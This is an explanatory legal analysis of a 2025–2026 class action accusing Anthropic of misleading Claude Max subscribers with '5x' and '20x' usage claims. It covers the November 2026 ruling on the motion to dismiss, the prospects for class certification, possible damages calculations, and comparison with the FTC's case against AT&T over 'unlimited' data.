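Kahn identifies three statements: the "5x" multiple, the "20x" multiple and the 50 percent saving. Anthropic's knowledge is the easiest part to prove, because it set the weekly limits itself and emailed subscribers the estimates from which Kahn calculated the shortfall. It is harder to prove that Anthropic should have realised buyers would expect the multiples to apply to a month.

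The UCL covers three kinds of business practice, and the plaintiffs need to prove only one.

Under the UCL, an *unlawful* practice is one that violates another law, so if Anthropic violated the CLRA or the FAL, it violated the UCL too. A *fraudulent* practice is one likely to deceive the public, so the reasonable consumer test applies here too.

A practice can be *unfair* without being deceptive. In the June complaint, Kahn described an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and substantially injures consumers, with no benefit that outweighs the harm. But the harm he listed was paying for Max because of misleading claims, so this theory added little to the other two. The plaintiffs later made a more distinct argument, that Anthropic unfairly tightened limits in the middle of paid billing periods, but the judge rejected it.

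Under the UCL, the plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. Kahn alleges that he overpaid. Both laws let private plaintiffs seek only court orders and restitution, so in federal court they also have to show that ordinary damages wouldn't be enough.

### Negligent misrepresentation

For this claim, the plaintiffs must prove that Anthropic stated something untrue as a fact, had no reasonable ground for believing it, and intended buyers to rely on it. They must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

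The analysis depends almost entirely on what the usage multiple meant. The statement was apparently true if the multiple applied to each session, but if it applied to a month, Anthropic could hardly have believed the statement, because it knew its own weekly limits. Anthropic's best argument is that it reasonably believed the multiple applied per session and didn't expect buyers to read it differently.

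California courts don't allow this claim for a careless promise, so Anthropic could also argue that the multiple was a promise about future usage and not a statement of fact. But the weekly limits already existed when Kahn bought Max, so the multiple compared two existing plans and was a statement about the present.

On reliance, Kahn argues that buyers had to trust Anthropic because they couldn't check the figures. They indeed couldn't check the ratio between the plans. But Anthropic can reply that it told Kahn in a July 2025 email that weekly limits existed, more than five months before he bought Max.

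### Breach of contract

To win on a contract claim, the plaintiffs must prove that a contract existed, that they did their part, that Anthropic broke the contract, and that the breach caused them damage. They did their part by paying, and the alleged damage is the overpayment. The dispute is over whether Anthropic broke a promise.

*Bodenburg* is the greatest threat to Kahn's claim on this point. A plaintiff must identify the specific promise the company broke, and courts interpret that promise by the words of the contract, not by what one side privately believed. Kahn's June complaint alleged that Anthropic failed to provide the usage multiples "as advertised", but it didn't quote a clause that promised them for a month or a week.

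The Northern District of California's *Bodenburg v. Apple Inc* (2024), which the Ninth Circuit later upheld, discusses another case that favours Anthropic. A customer bought a SanDisk flash drive labelled 64 gigabytes and expected binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than decimal ones. An asterisk on the package pointed to a note defining a gigabyte as one billion bytes. The customer lost because the company had delivered what it promised, and not reading the definition was no excuse.

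Anthropic could likewise argue that "per session" on its help page defined the multiple. Fine print matters more in a contract claim than under the consumer statutes, because people who agree to a contract are normally bound by all of its terms, even those they didn't read. But the SanDisk definition was on the package, and Anthropic's help pages may not be part of the contract.

Some rules of interpretation also favour Kahn. Courts give contract words their ordinary meaning, and if that and other rules leave a term uncertain, California law generally favours the reading of the party that didn't write it. Anthropic wrote the whole contract. Its promise also included a number, unlike Apple's promise of "additional storage".

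### The implied covenant

To prove a breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, the plaintiffs must show that they had a contract with Anthropic and did their part, and that Anthropic harmed them by unfairly depriving them of the contract's benefits.

This claim is most useful where a contract gives one side discretion. Anthropic reserved the right to adjust its limits, but the covenant requires it to use that right fairly. If Anthropic cut the weekly limit to a single session's worth, for example, "20x per session" would still be accurate, but the plan would be nearly useless to a daily user.

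However, the covenant can't create a promise that the parties never made. If the contract offered twenty times the usage per session but no particular amount per week, the plaintiffs can't use the covenant to claim twenty times the weekly usage. They would need to show that Anthropic used its discretion unfairly, which is difficult for Kahn because the weekly limits were in place before he bought Max.

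### Why California law, and why San Francisco?

Kahn lives outside California, as do about 82 percent of Max buyers by his estimate. If California's consumer statutes protected only Californians, these buyers would have to rely on their own states' laws, which would make a single nationwide case much harder to manage.

He gives two reasons for applying California law to everyone. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and makes its marketing and product decisions there. It also chose California law in the Consumer Terms that every subscriber had to accept. The FAL supports the first reason, because it covers statements made from California to the public in any state.

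The clause in the Consumer Terms is less clear than Kahn suggests. It applies California law to the "Terms", so Anthropic could argue that it covers contract claims but not claims about advertising. But under the same clause, subscribers "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". Together, that reading and the waiver might leave a buyer in Ohio with no consumer protection claim under either state's law, which a court would probably be reluctant to accept. *Bodenburg* doesn't settle the question, because although Apple's terms also chose California law and Bodenburg also proposed a nationwide class, she lived in California and lost before the court needed to decide it.

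The Consumer Terms also require disputes to be heard only in the state or federal courts in San Francisco. Many companies instead require arbitration, a private process that usually handles one customer at a time, so an arbitration clause can end a class action before anyone considers its merits. Few people would arbitrate on their own over a few hundred dollars.

Other AI companies have fought over where users' claims should be heard. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, failed to move a user's privacy suit to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The judge found that xAI's sign-up and chat screens didn't make its terms conspicuous enough to hold users to a clause requiring them to sue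 elsewhere.

Kahn avoided that dispute by suing where Anthropic's terms required. But he relies on subscribers having ticked a box to accept those terms, so he would struggle to argue that they aren't bound by the parts that help Anthropic.

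## What did the court decide in November 2026?

On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of the six claims against Anthropic to go ahead: negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and, for Solomon Smith only, the claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA). Tse dismissed the rest but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. His main conclusion was that "the advertising in question is plausibly misleading, so the case will move forward".

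Magistrate judges assist the district judges who run most federal cases. They can decide a motion to dismiss only if both sides consent. Otherwise, they recommend a result to a district judge. Tse issued an order rather than a recommendation, so Anthropic and the plaintiffs had presumably agreed to let him handle the case.

### A monthly price and a monthly allowance

Tse first considered how Anthropic sells its paid plans, which it distinguishes mainly by usage. He reasoned that because subscribers pay by the month, they could plausibly expect five or twenty times Pro's usage per month, but he wrote that they don't get that much.

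Tse took the size of the shortfall from the plaintiffs' weekly figures for Sonnet 4. His reasoning hardly depends on the exact figure for Max 20x, and it would work just as well with the tenfold weekly usage that Anthropic advertised for its $200 plan in November.

Tse also wrote that Max subscribers do get five or twenty times Pro's usage in each five-hour session. The ruling therefore depends on which period a buyer would have thought those multiples applied to, not on whether Anthropic gave people smaller sessions than it advertised.

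The legal standard helped the plaintiffs. Tse took the reasonable consumer test from *Bodenburg*, the iCloud case that the customer lost, and the standard for dismissal from *Whiteside*, the baby wipes case. Under *Whiteside*, a judge can dismiss a claim like this only if the advertisement itself makes it impossible to prove that a reasonable consumer is likely to be deceived. Anthropic could therefore lose the motion even if its interpretation of "20x more usage" was reasonable, and perhaps even if it was better than the plaintiffs'.

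Tse cited Kahn's 15 percent session, Smith's rationing, and one of the anonymous complaints as examples of subscribers' surprise and frustration. These examples show that people reached the weekly limit sooner than they wanted, but they are weaker evidence of what buyers thought "20x" meant when they paid. The plaintiffs didn't need better evidence to survive this motion, but they will need it later.

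The most debatable step is Tse's inference from monthly payment to monthly usage. A gym can charge by the month and still limit members to one class a day, but it would normally say that the limit is daily. Anthropic didn't specify a period in its main sales line. The inference therefore seems reasonable, at least for people who had never used Claude before.

### Why the disclosures didn't end the case

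Anthropic replied that confusion was unlikely to be widespread or reasonable, because its website disclosed both the weekly and session limits. Tse answered, in a passage quoted by Constantin, that the explanation of the session limits was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". According to 凤凰网, which relayed a Reuters report, he considered that too far away to justify dismissing the case at this stage.

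Part of the claim in *Whiteside* failed because of an asterisk, so Anthropic might have expected the asterisk on its sales page to help its defense more than it did. The two results are compatible if an asterisk's effect depends on what a customer learns by following it. Anthropic's led to a notice that mentioned limits but not sessions, according to Radar Digital.

A shopper knows to look at the back of a packet of wipes, but a customer who has already read that limits apply has no particular reason to suspect that another page changes the meaning of "20x". One could fairly object to counting links, since opening two web pages takes a few seconds, about as long as turning over the packet, but this difference would remain.

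Anthropic can raise the help pages again later in the case, when it may have evidence of how customers used them. If its web records showed that most Max buyers had opened the per-session explanation before paying, the two links would matter much less. Records showing that very few had opened it would help the plaintiffs.

### Does the consumer statute apply?

Anthropic made two other arguments against the CLRA claim. It said that Max was neither a "good" nor a "service", and that Kahn and Smith were not "consumers".

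Tse rejected the argument about goods and services. That argument was potentially the more damaging of the two, because it would have barred every Max subscriber from suing under the act, however misleading the advertising was. The plaintiffs could hardly have avoided it by rewriting their complaint, since it depended on what Max is.

The argument about consumers succeeded against Kahn but not against Smith. Tse found that Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that his use was personal and not commercial. In June, Kahn had described his use in the act's own words, and federal judges don't have to accept a statement that repeats a legal requirement without giving facts that would make it true.

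Kahn could supply those facts by saying what he built with Claude Code, whether anyone paid him for it, and whether an employer paid for his subscription. If he mostly used Max for his job, rewriting the complaint won't help. He would still have his contract and negligent misrepresentation claims, which don't require personal use.

This matters to others besides Kahn, who bought Max 20x. Smith's allegations, as Tse describes them, concern Max 5x, where the evidence of a shortfall is weaker. Without Kahn, the plaintiffs would be relying on that weaker evidence for their claim under their strongest statute.

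### The result for each claim

The table combines Tse's account of the CLRA claim with press reports of the other results. A dash marks a point that Constantin, Radar Digital and 凤凰网 do not settle.

| Claim or request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CLRA, Smith | Goes ahead | The advertising is plausibly misleading, and Anthropic's other objections failed |
| CLRA, Kahn | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Too little detail about personal use |
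| False Advertising Law (FAL) | Dismissed, with leave to amend | — |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Dismissed, with leave to amend | — |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead | — |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | — |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Apparently dismissed, with leave to amend | — |
| Injunction | — | — |

Constantin's article, which relays a Courthouse News report, mentions permission to amend only for Kahn's CLRA claim. Tse's introduction lets the plaintiffs amend all the dismissed claims.

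#### False advertising and unfair competition

Tse called the advertising plausibly misleading but dismissed the false advertising claim. The claim can't have failed because the advertising was clear, since the FAL uses the same reasonable consumer test as the CLRA. According to Mealey's, Anthropic argued in its August motion that the "impermissible leaps" in Kahn's reading also defeated his unfair competition claims. That argument can't explain the dismissal either, because Tse had just accepted Kahn's reading as plausible.

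The most likely explanation is that neither law gives private plaintiffs ordinary damages. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs in federal court can't get restitution for past harm under California's consumer laws unless they show that ordinary damages would be inadequate. Kahn and Smith want the amount they overpaid, which they can seek as damages through their other claims.

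This would explain why the three surviving claims all allow damages, while the two that don't allow them failed. It would also explain why the UCL claim failed even though Smith's CLRA claim survived. A CLRA violation normally counts as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL, so the CLRA claim should otherwise have kept the UCL claim alive.

If that was the reason, the dismissals don't weaken the accusation that Anthropic misled people. But a freelance programmer who bought Max for work can't use the CLRA, and now has only the contract and negligent misrepresentation claims unless the plaintiffs can revive one of the dismissed claims.

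#### Negligent misrepresentation and contract

The misrepresentation claim survived, which fits Tse's main conclusion. If a reasonable buyer could read "20x more usage than Pro" as describing monthly usage, the statement could also be false.

The contract result is more surprising, because the customer in *Bodenburg* lost her contract claim for failing to identify a specific promise that Apple broke. Anthropic's "never promised" argument, which Law360 reported in September, was similar. Summarising the facts in his discussion of the CLRA, Tse wrote that Anthropic "promises" Max subscribers five or twenty times Pro's usage. That wording doesn't settle what the contract means, but it suggests that he saw a more definite commitment in Anthropic's numbers than the Ninth Circuit saw in Apple's "additional storage".

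Judges also tend to put off deciding a contract dispute when the words have more than one reasonable meaning, because evidence of how the parties understood them may help. The phrase "20x more usage" is a good candidate for such a delay because it has no stated time period.

#### Changes to the limits in mid-month

According to Constantin, Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. The article doesn't name the claim's legal basis, but its description fits both the implied covenant and the UCL's ban on unfair practices. Neither Constantin nor Radar Digital lists the implied covenant among the surviving claims, so Tse almost certainly dismissed that claim.

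Anthropic introduced its peak-hour rule on 26 March 2026, so a subscriber who had paid on 20 March got six days on the old terms and the rest of the month on worse ones. But Anthropic had reserved the right to adjust its limits. To revive this claim, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that a particular change took away much of what they had already paid for.

#### An injunction

Kahn asked in June for court orders as well as money. Losing the FAL and UCL claims doesn't necessarily end that request, because the CLRA also allows a judge to order a company to stop a deceptive practice, and Smith's claim under that act remains in the case.

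### How the ruling was received

The early coverage was mostly straight news. Constantin, Radar Digital and 凤凰网 quote no outside lawyers or academics, and neither side had commented when Constantin's article was published.

Constantin led with the "key claims" that Anthropic must face, while Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* also stressed that Tse had "trimmed" the case. Both descriptions are accurate, since half of the claims survived. The plaintiffs still fared better than Anthropic, because Tse found their interpretation plausible and kept the claims through which they can seek damages. The 凤凰网 headline, roughly "$200 a month but not 20 times?", could make readers think the court had confirmed a shortfall.

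Tse took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and tested none of their figures, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic's advertising was misleading, as Radar Digital says.

### What remains undecided

Tse decided that buyers could plausibly read the multiples as monthly. The plaintiffs still have to prove that a significant portion of buyers would read them that way, and Anthropic can respond with its own customer survey.

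He also didn't approve a class, so Kahn and Smith are still suing only for themselves. Other Max subscribers have won nothing yet and aren't bound by the result.

Anthropic normally can't appeal a ruling like this right away, because it doesn't end the case. Other judges don't have to follow it, since only decisions of higher courts bind them. A company facing a similar suit over usage limits could cite Tse's reasoning about monthly prices or argue against it, and a different judge could reach the opposite conclusion about the same words.

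## What could subscribers recover, and what stands in the way?

Nobody can claim money from Anthropic yet. In *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026*, Levine (2026) told subscribers in July that the case had no approved class and no settlement, and the November ruling didn't change that. If the plaintiffs win, a Max 20x subscriber might get between nothing and about $140 for each month they paid, depending mostly on how the court values the missing usage. But Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith must first persuade the judge to let them sue on behalf of other subscribers.

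### Where the case stands in December 2026

According to Radar Digital, the plaintiffs had until 2 December to file a new complaint. If they didn't, Anthropic has to respond to the existing one by 16 December. The early coverage of the ruling appeared weeks before the first deadline, so it doesn't show whether they filed. It also doesn't mention a trial date or settlement talks.

Kahn has good reason to file a new complaint, because his claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) needs more detail about his personal use. But that would let Anthropic file another motion to dismiss, which could add months to the case.

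If the plaintiffs keep the current complaint, Anthropic has to admit or deny each allegation. Its answers could be informative. A defendant can say it doesn't know whether an allegation is true, but Anthropic can hardly say that about its own weekly limits.

### From evidence to trial

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Anthropic's records of the actual limits on each plan since August 2025 would be the most useful documents for the plaintiffs, because they would replace the estimates both sides now rely on. The plaintiffs will also want every version of the sales pages and any internal discussion of why Anthropic wrote "per session" on some pages but not others. Anthropic will want to know what Kahn and Smith used Claude for and when they first noticed the weekly limit. It will probably ask the judge to keep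 its limits confidential, so the public may never see the figures.

The plaintiffs then ask the judge to certify the class, which means approving the case as a class action. Either side can ask the Ninth Circuit to review that decision immediately, though the appeals court can refuse. If the judge certifies a class seeking money, its members receive notice and can opt out.

Either side can also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Anthropic might win this way if a good survey found that almost nobody read "20x more usage than Pro" as a monthly figure. Otherwise the case goes to trial, and Kahn has asked for a jury.

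This process is slow. In *Roiz et al. v. California Physicians Service et al* (2026), an unrelated case in the same court, Judge William Orrick heard motions to dismiss in August 2026 and set a December 2027 deadline for the class certification motion. The same 16-month gap in Kahn's case would put the deadline in March 2028. Judges set their own schedules, so this is only a rough guide.

Most class actions that survive this long settle. Certification puts a lot of pressure on a defendant to settle, because it turns a dispute over two people's subscriptions into one over thousands. Anthropic could also settle with Kahn and Smith alone before certification. Other subscribers would get nothing from that deal, but they could still sue. A settlement for the whole class needs the judge's approval, and members can object to it.

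### Would a judge approve this class?

Federal rules set four basic requirements for a class. It must have too many members to join the suit one by one, and they must share at least one important question. The plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the other members' claims, and the plaintiffs and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. To recover money for the class, the plaintiffs must also show that the shared questions matter more than the individual ones (*predominance*) and that a class action is better than the alternatives (*superiority*). They need evidence because the judge no longer assumes their allegations are true.

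The class should be large enough, since Kahn estimates that it has thousands of members. Kahn also seems to have a strong argument for superiority, the requirement that a class action be a better way to resolve the dispute than individual suits. Kahn argues that most subscribers couldn't afford to sue by themselves, and few lawyers would take a case worth a few hundred dollars.

The main dispute will be over predominance, which means whether the questions common to all subscribers outweigh the individual ones. The plaintiffs argue that Anthropic offered every buyer the same two usage multiples at the same two prices, then applied the same limits to everyone on a plan. The reasonable consumer test helps them because it depends on how a typical buyer would read the words, so it doesn't require a separate inquiry into each subscriber. California law also lets a court infer that buyers relied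 on a statement if the company made it to all of them and it would have mattered to a reasonable person.

#### People who saw different pages

That inference fails if many members never saw the statement. In *Mazza v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a class of Acura buyers who said Honda had oversold a braking system. Honda had advertised the system so little that the court couldn't assume every buyer had seen the ads.

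Kahn is in a better position than the Acura buyers, because website customers must go through the payment page to buy Max, and he says that page showed the multiples. But his screenshots come from 2026, and his proposed class starts in April 2025. Anthropic also changed its wording elsewhere, for example by adding "per session" to its help page on Max usage in the second half of 2025.

If the payment page stayed the same throughout, these differences probably won't defeat the class, because the judge can focus on the page that everyone saw. If Anthropic added "per session" to that page for some months, the plaintiffs may have to exclude anyone who bought Max then.

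#### People who bought before the weekly limits

The proposed class period starts more than four months before the weekly limits did, but the plaintiffs could easily fix this by counting only payments for usage after 28 August 2025. Anthropic's billing records would show those payments.

The end date also needs care, because the June complaint covers purchases up to "the present", but Anthropic renamed both plans on 30 October 2026 and began to advertise weekly multiples. Someone who signed up in November saw a different offer. The case of existing subscribers is less clear, because they had bought under the old wording.

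#### People who use Claude for work

Smith's CLRA claim covers only Max subscriptions bought for personal, family or household use. Anthropic knows who bought Max, but its billing records don't show why they bought it, and a student's coding project could look the same as a freelancer's.

The plaintiffs could restrict the CLRA class to personal users and ask members to confirm their use on a form. In *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs don't have to prove in advance that every member can be easily identified. Anthropic would reply that many people use one subscription for both work and hobbies, and that sorting them would take thousands of small inquiries. The contract claim doesn't require this sorting.

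#### People who never reached a limit

Many Max subscribers probably never used up a week's allowance. Whether they lost anything depends on what they were buying. If a carton labelled as a dozen eggs holds nine, the buyer has overpaid even if they only eat eight. Kahn sees Max the same way. Anthropic can argue that a subscription gives access to a service, and that someone who always had as much access as they wanted lost nothing.

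The plaintiffs' theory is that the advertising raised the price for everybody, regardless of how much each subscriber used the service. Having some unharmed members doesn't automatically rule out a class, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), a price-fixing case about canned tuna. But the court still has to find a way to keep unharmed people from collecting damages.

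#### People outside California

*Mazza* is also a problem for a nationwide class under California's consumer statutes. The Ninth Circuit held that the law of the state where each person bought the car should govern their consumer protection claim. Kahn has an argument the Acura buyers didn't have, because Anthropic's terms choose California law. If that argument fails, he might have to limit the CLRA class to Californians, about 18 percent of class members by his estimate. The terms' choice of California law applies much more clearly to the contract claim.

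#### Kahn and Smith as representatives

Kahn bought both Max plans, so he can represent buyers of either on the contract claim. Smith's allegations concern Max 5x, and Anthropic may argue that someone who never bought Max 20x can't represent those who did. This argument matters for the CLRA claim if Kahn can't fix his part of that claim.

The contract claim seems the easiest to certify because it treats personal and business users alike and has the best chance of supporting a nationwide class. Its weakness is on the merits, since the plaintiffs still have to prove that Anthropic promised a weekly or monthly multiple.

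### What the surviving claims could pay

The CLRA allows the widest range of remedies, including damages, a court order to stop the practice and legal fees for a plaintiff who wins. In June, Kahn defined the damages as "all amounts paid" for Max. A full refund is unlikely because subscribers got a working product, and courts usually subtract the value of what a buyer received.

The CLRA requires 30 days' notice before a claim for damages, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem without paying for a lawsuit. To block damages for a whole class, the company has to make a reasonable effort to find the other affected customers, offer them a remedy and stop the practice. Anthropic kept the disputed wording for at least two months after Kahn sued, so it doesn't seem to have used this option.

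Contract damages normally put the customer where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. Here, that could be far more than subscribers paid. Botfarm estimated that a full week's usage on Max 20x was worth about $1,100 at API prices. If Anthropic promised twenty times Pro's weekly usage and delivered ten, each subscriber would be missing another $1,100 of usage a week, on a plan that cost about $47 a week. A court is unlikely to award that much to subscribers who would never have used the extra capacity. Kahn asks only for the amount that subscribers overpaid.

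Negligent misrepresentation usually leads to a similar measure, the difference between what a buyer paid and what they got.

Tse dismissed the claims under the two statutes whose main remedy was restitution, the return of money that the company shouldn't have kept. Reviving those claims might not add much to what subscribers could recover, because a subscriber can't collect the same overpayment twice.

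Some subscribers, including Kahn, also bought extra usage after reaching a limit. Anthropic's records would show how much each person spent, but not how much they would have spent if the weekly allowance had been larger.

Anthropic can also argue that subscribers who kept paying after they hit the weekly limit were no longer deceived, since Max is a monthly subscription and they could have cancelled before the next payment. Kahn reached the limit within weeks of his April upgrade and sued in June, so he renewed Max 20x at most once after finding out. A subscriber who kept renewing for a year has a weaker claim to the later payments.

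### An illustrative overpayment

There are two simple ways to estimate the overpayment. The figures below are illustrations that neither side has proposed in court. They are based on Anthropic's July 2025 estimates for Sonnet 4, under which Max 5x subscribers would get 3.5 times Pro's weekly hours and Max 20x subscribers would get six times.

The first method refunds the share of the price that corresponds to the advertised usage Anthropic didn't deliver. Max 5x delivered 70 percent of its advertised usage, so the refund is 30 percent of $100, or $30 a month. Max 20x delivered 30 percent, so the refund is 70 percent of $200, or $140 a month.

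The second method values the delivered usage at Pro's price of $20 a month. On Max 5x, 3.5 times Pro's usage is worth $70, which leaves an overpayment of $30. On Max 20x, six times Pro's usage is worth $120, which leaves $80.

The table also repeats both calculations with the weekly multiples of five and ten that Anthropic published in autumn 2026. The last column applies each method to Kahn's four payments for Max 5x and two for Max 20x, totaling roughly $800.

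| Method | Max 5x, per month | Max 20x, per month | Kahn's six payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the undelivered share, July 2025 ratios | $30 | $140 | $400 |
| Value usage at Pro's price, July 2025 ratios | $30 | $80 | $280 |
| Refund the undelivered share, autumn 2026 ratios | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| Value usage at Pro's price, autumn 2026 ratios | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two methods give the same result for Max 5x because its advertised price per unit was the same as Pro's. They give different results for Max 20x because Anthropic advertised a 50 percent saving, and only the first method gives the subscriber the benefit of it.

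So the choice of method matters about as much as the choice of ratio. If the autumn 2026 ratios already applied when Kahn bought Max 20x, Anthropic could owe him either $100 for each month he had the plan or nothing, depending on the method.

A court might accept neither method. Both treat the whole price as payment for weekly usage, but a Max 20x subscriber also got priority access, early access to new features, and twenty times Pro's usage per session, which has some value to a person who works in long bursts. Both methods also value every unit of usage equally, though the twentieth Pro-sized allowance is probably worth much less to most people than the first.

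Using Sonnet 4 ratios for the whole period would be another weakness, because Anthropic replaced the model and kept adjusting the limits. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 usage promotion* (2025) doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for the last week of December. During a temporary 50 percent increase in summer 2026, a plan that normally gave six times Pro's weekly usage gave nine times Pro's ordinary allowance in Claude Code. Anthropic may want credit for that increase, but the plaintiffs would answer that Pro subscribers got it too, so the multiple was still six.

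### What a price-premium study would measure

The plaintiffs will probably hire an economist to estimate the *price premium*, the extra amount people paid because of the misleading claim. The usual tool is a conjoint survey, in which participants choose repeatedly between imaginary plans that differ in price, usage, available models and other features. The economist uses their choices to estimate how much they would pay for each feature.

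For Max 20x, the survey could describe one plan as "20x more usage than Pro" and another as "20x more usage per session and 10x more per week", keeping everything else the same. If buyers valued the first at $200 a month and the second at $170, the premium would be $30 a month. The method suits a class action because every Max 20x subscriber would have overpaid by that amount, including those who never reached a limit.

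The premium has to match the plaintiffs' theory. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class whose damages model included losses from theories no longer in the case. A survey about Max should therefore measure only the effect of the missing time period, not complaints about slow service or the usage bars.

The plaintiffs may not have to run the survey before certification, though its design must be reliable. In *Lytle v. Nutramax Laboratories* (2024), which concerned a joint supplement for dogs, the Ninth Circuit upheld class certification even though the plaintiffs' expert had designed a conjoint study but not yet carried it out.

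A survey measures what buyers say they would pay, but the market price also depends on what the seller would accept. Anthropic can point out that it kept the price of the $200 plan the same when it began to advertise it with ten times Pro's weekly usage. Since the clearer description didn't lower the price, the old one may not have raised it.

That comparison is imperfect because Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers at the same time, which made the plan more attractive. An unchanged price also doesn't show how many people cancelled or chose the cheaper plan. But if subscriber numbers barely changed, Anthropic could argue that the premium was small.

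### Could the court order Anthropic to change its advertising?

A change in Anthropic's advertising has partly addressed Kahn's request for an injunction. He wanted the court to stop Anthropic from advertising multiples that its plans didn't deliver over a week or a month. Since the renaming, Anthropic has specified the weekly period when describing the $100 plan, which is close to the disclosure he said was missing.

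A company can't normally end a request for an injunction just by changing its behaviour after someone sues, since it could change back. The court would ask whether Anthropic might reasonably be expected to return to the old wording. Anthropic might also argue that Kahn and Smith now know how the limits work and can't be fooled again. The Ninth Circuit limited that argument in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), a case about "flushable" wipes. It let a deceived customer seek an injunction because she couldn't trust the label in future.

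Although no one would receive money from it, an order could still be useful if it required Anthropic to state the period beside every usage multiple, or to tell subscribers when it changes the ratio between plans.

### The AT&T case as a benchmark

The closest well-known precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's case against AT&T over "unlimited" mobile data. AT&T stopped selling the unlimited plan to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing customers keep it, typically for $30 a month. In 2011 it began slowing their connections for the rest of the billing month once they passed a data threshold, in some cases as low as 2 gigabytes. They could still use as much data as they liked, but the connection was often too slow for video or maps.

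The Commission sued in October 2014, in the same federal court where Kahn later sued Anthropic. It alleged that AT&T had slowed service for more than 3.5 million customers, over 25 million times in total, without adequately telling them. AT&T argued that the agency had no authority over phone companies, and that question took until February 2018 to resolve. They settled in November 2019 for $60 million.

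That comes to about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers, just over half of one month's data charge. AT&T credited current customers' bills and sent cheques to former customers. In 2023 the Commission was still inviting former customers to claim what was left.

AT&T also agreed not to advertise the speed or amount of its data without prominently disclosing any important restrictions, and fine print and hyperlinks weren't enough. Tse had the same concern about Anthropic's help pages, but the settlement binds only AT&T.

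The two cases differ in ways that make it hard to predict a payment for Max subscribers from that $17. A month of Max costs three to seven times as much as AT&T's data plan, which suggests larger refunds. But AT&T's customers had a simpler complaint, because "unlimited" has a plain meaning and AT&T began slowing their data after they had signed up. Kahn has to establish what "20x" meant, and he bought Max when the weekly limits already existed.

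AT&T's records also showed whose connections it had slowed, and the settlement paid only those customers. A settlement with Anthropic could likewise favour subscribers who reached a weekly limit, even though Kahn wants to include everyone who bought Max. Limiting it to them would mean larger payments to fewer people.

Unlike the Commission, Kahn and Smith need the court to certify a class, and their lawyers would normally take a share of any class settlement, often about a quarter. Kahn's case should avoid the three-year fight over the agency's authority, but subscribers hoping for a refund will probably still wait years.
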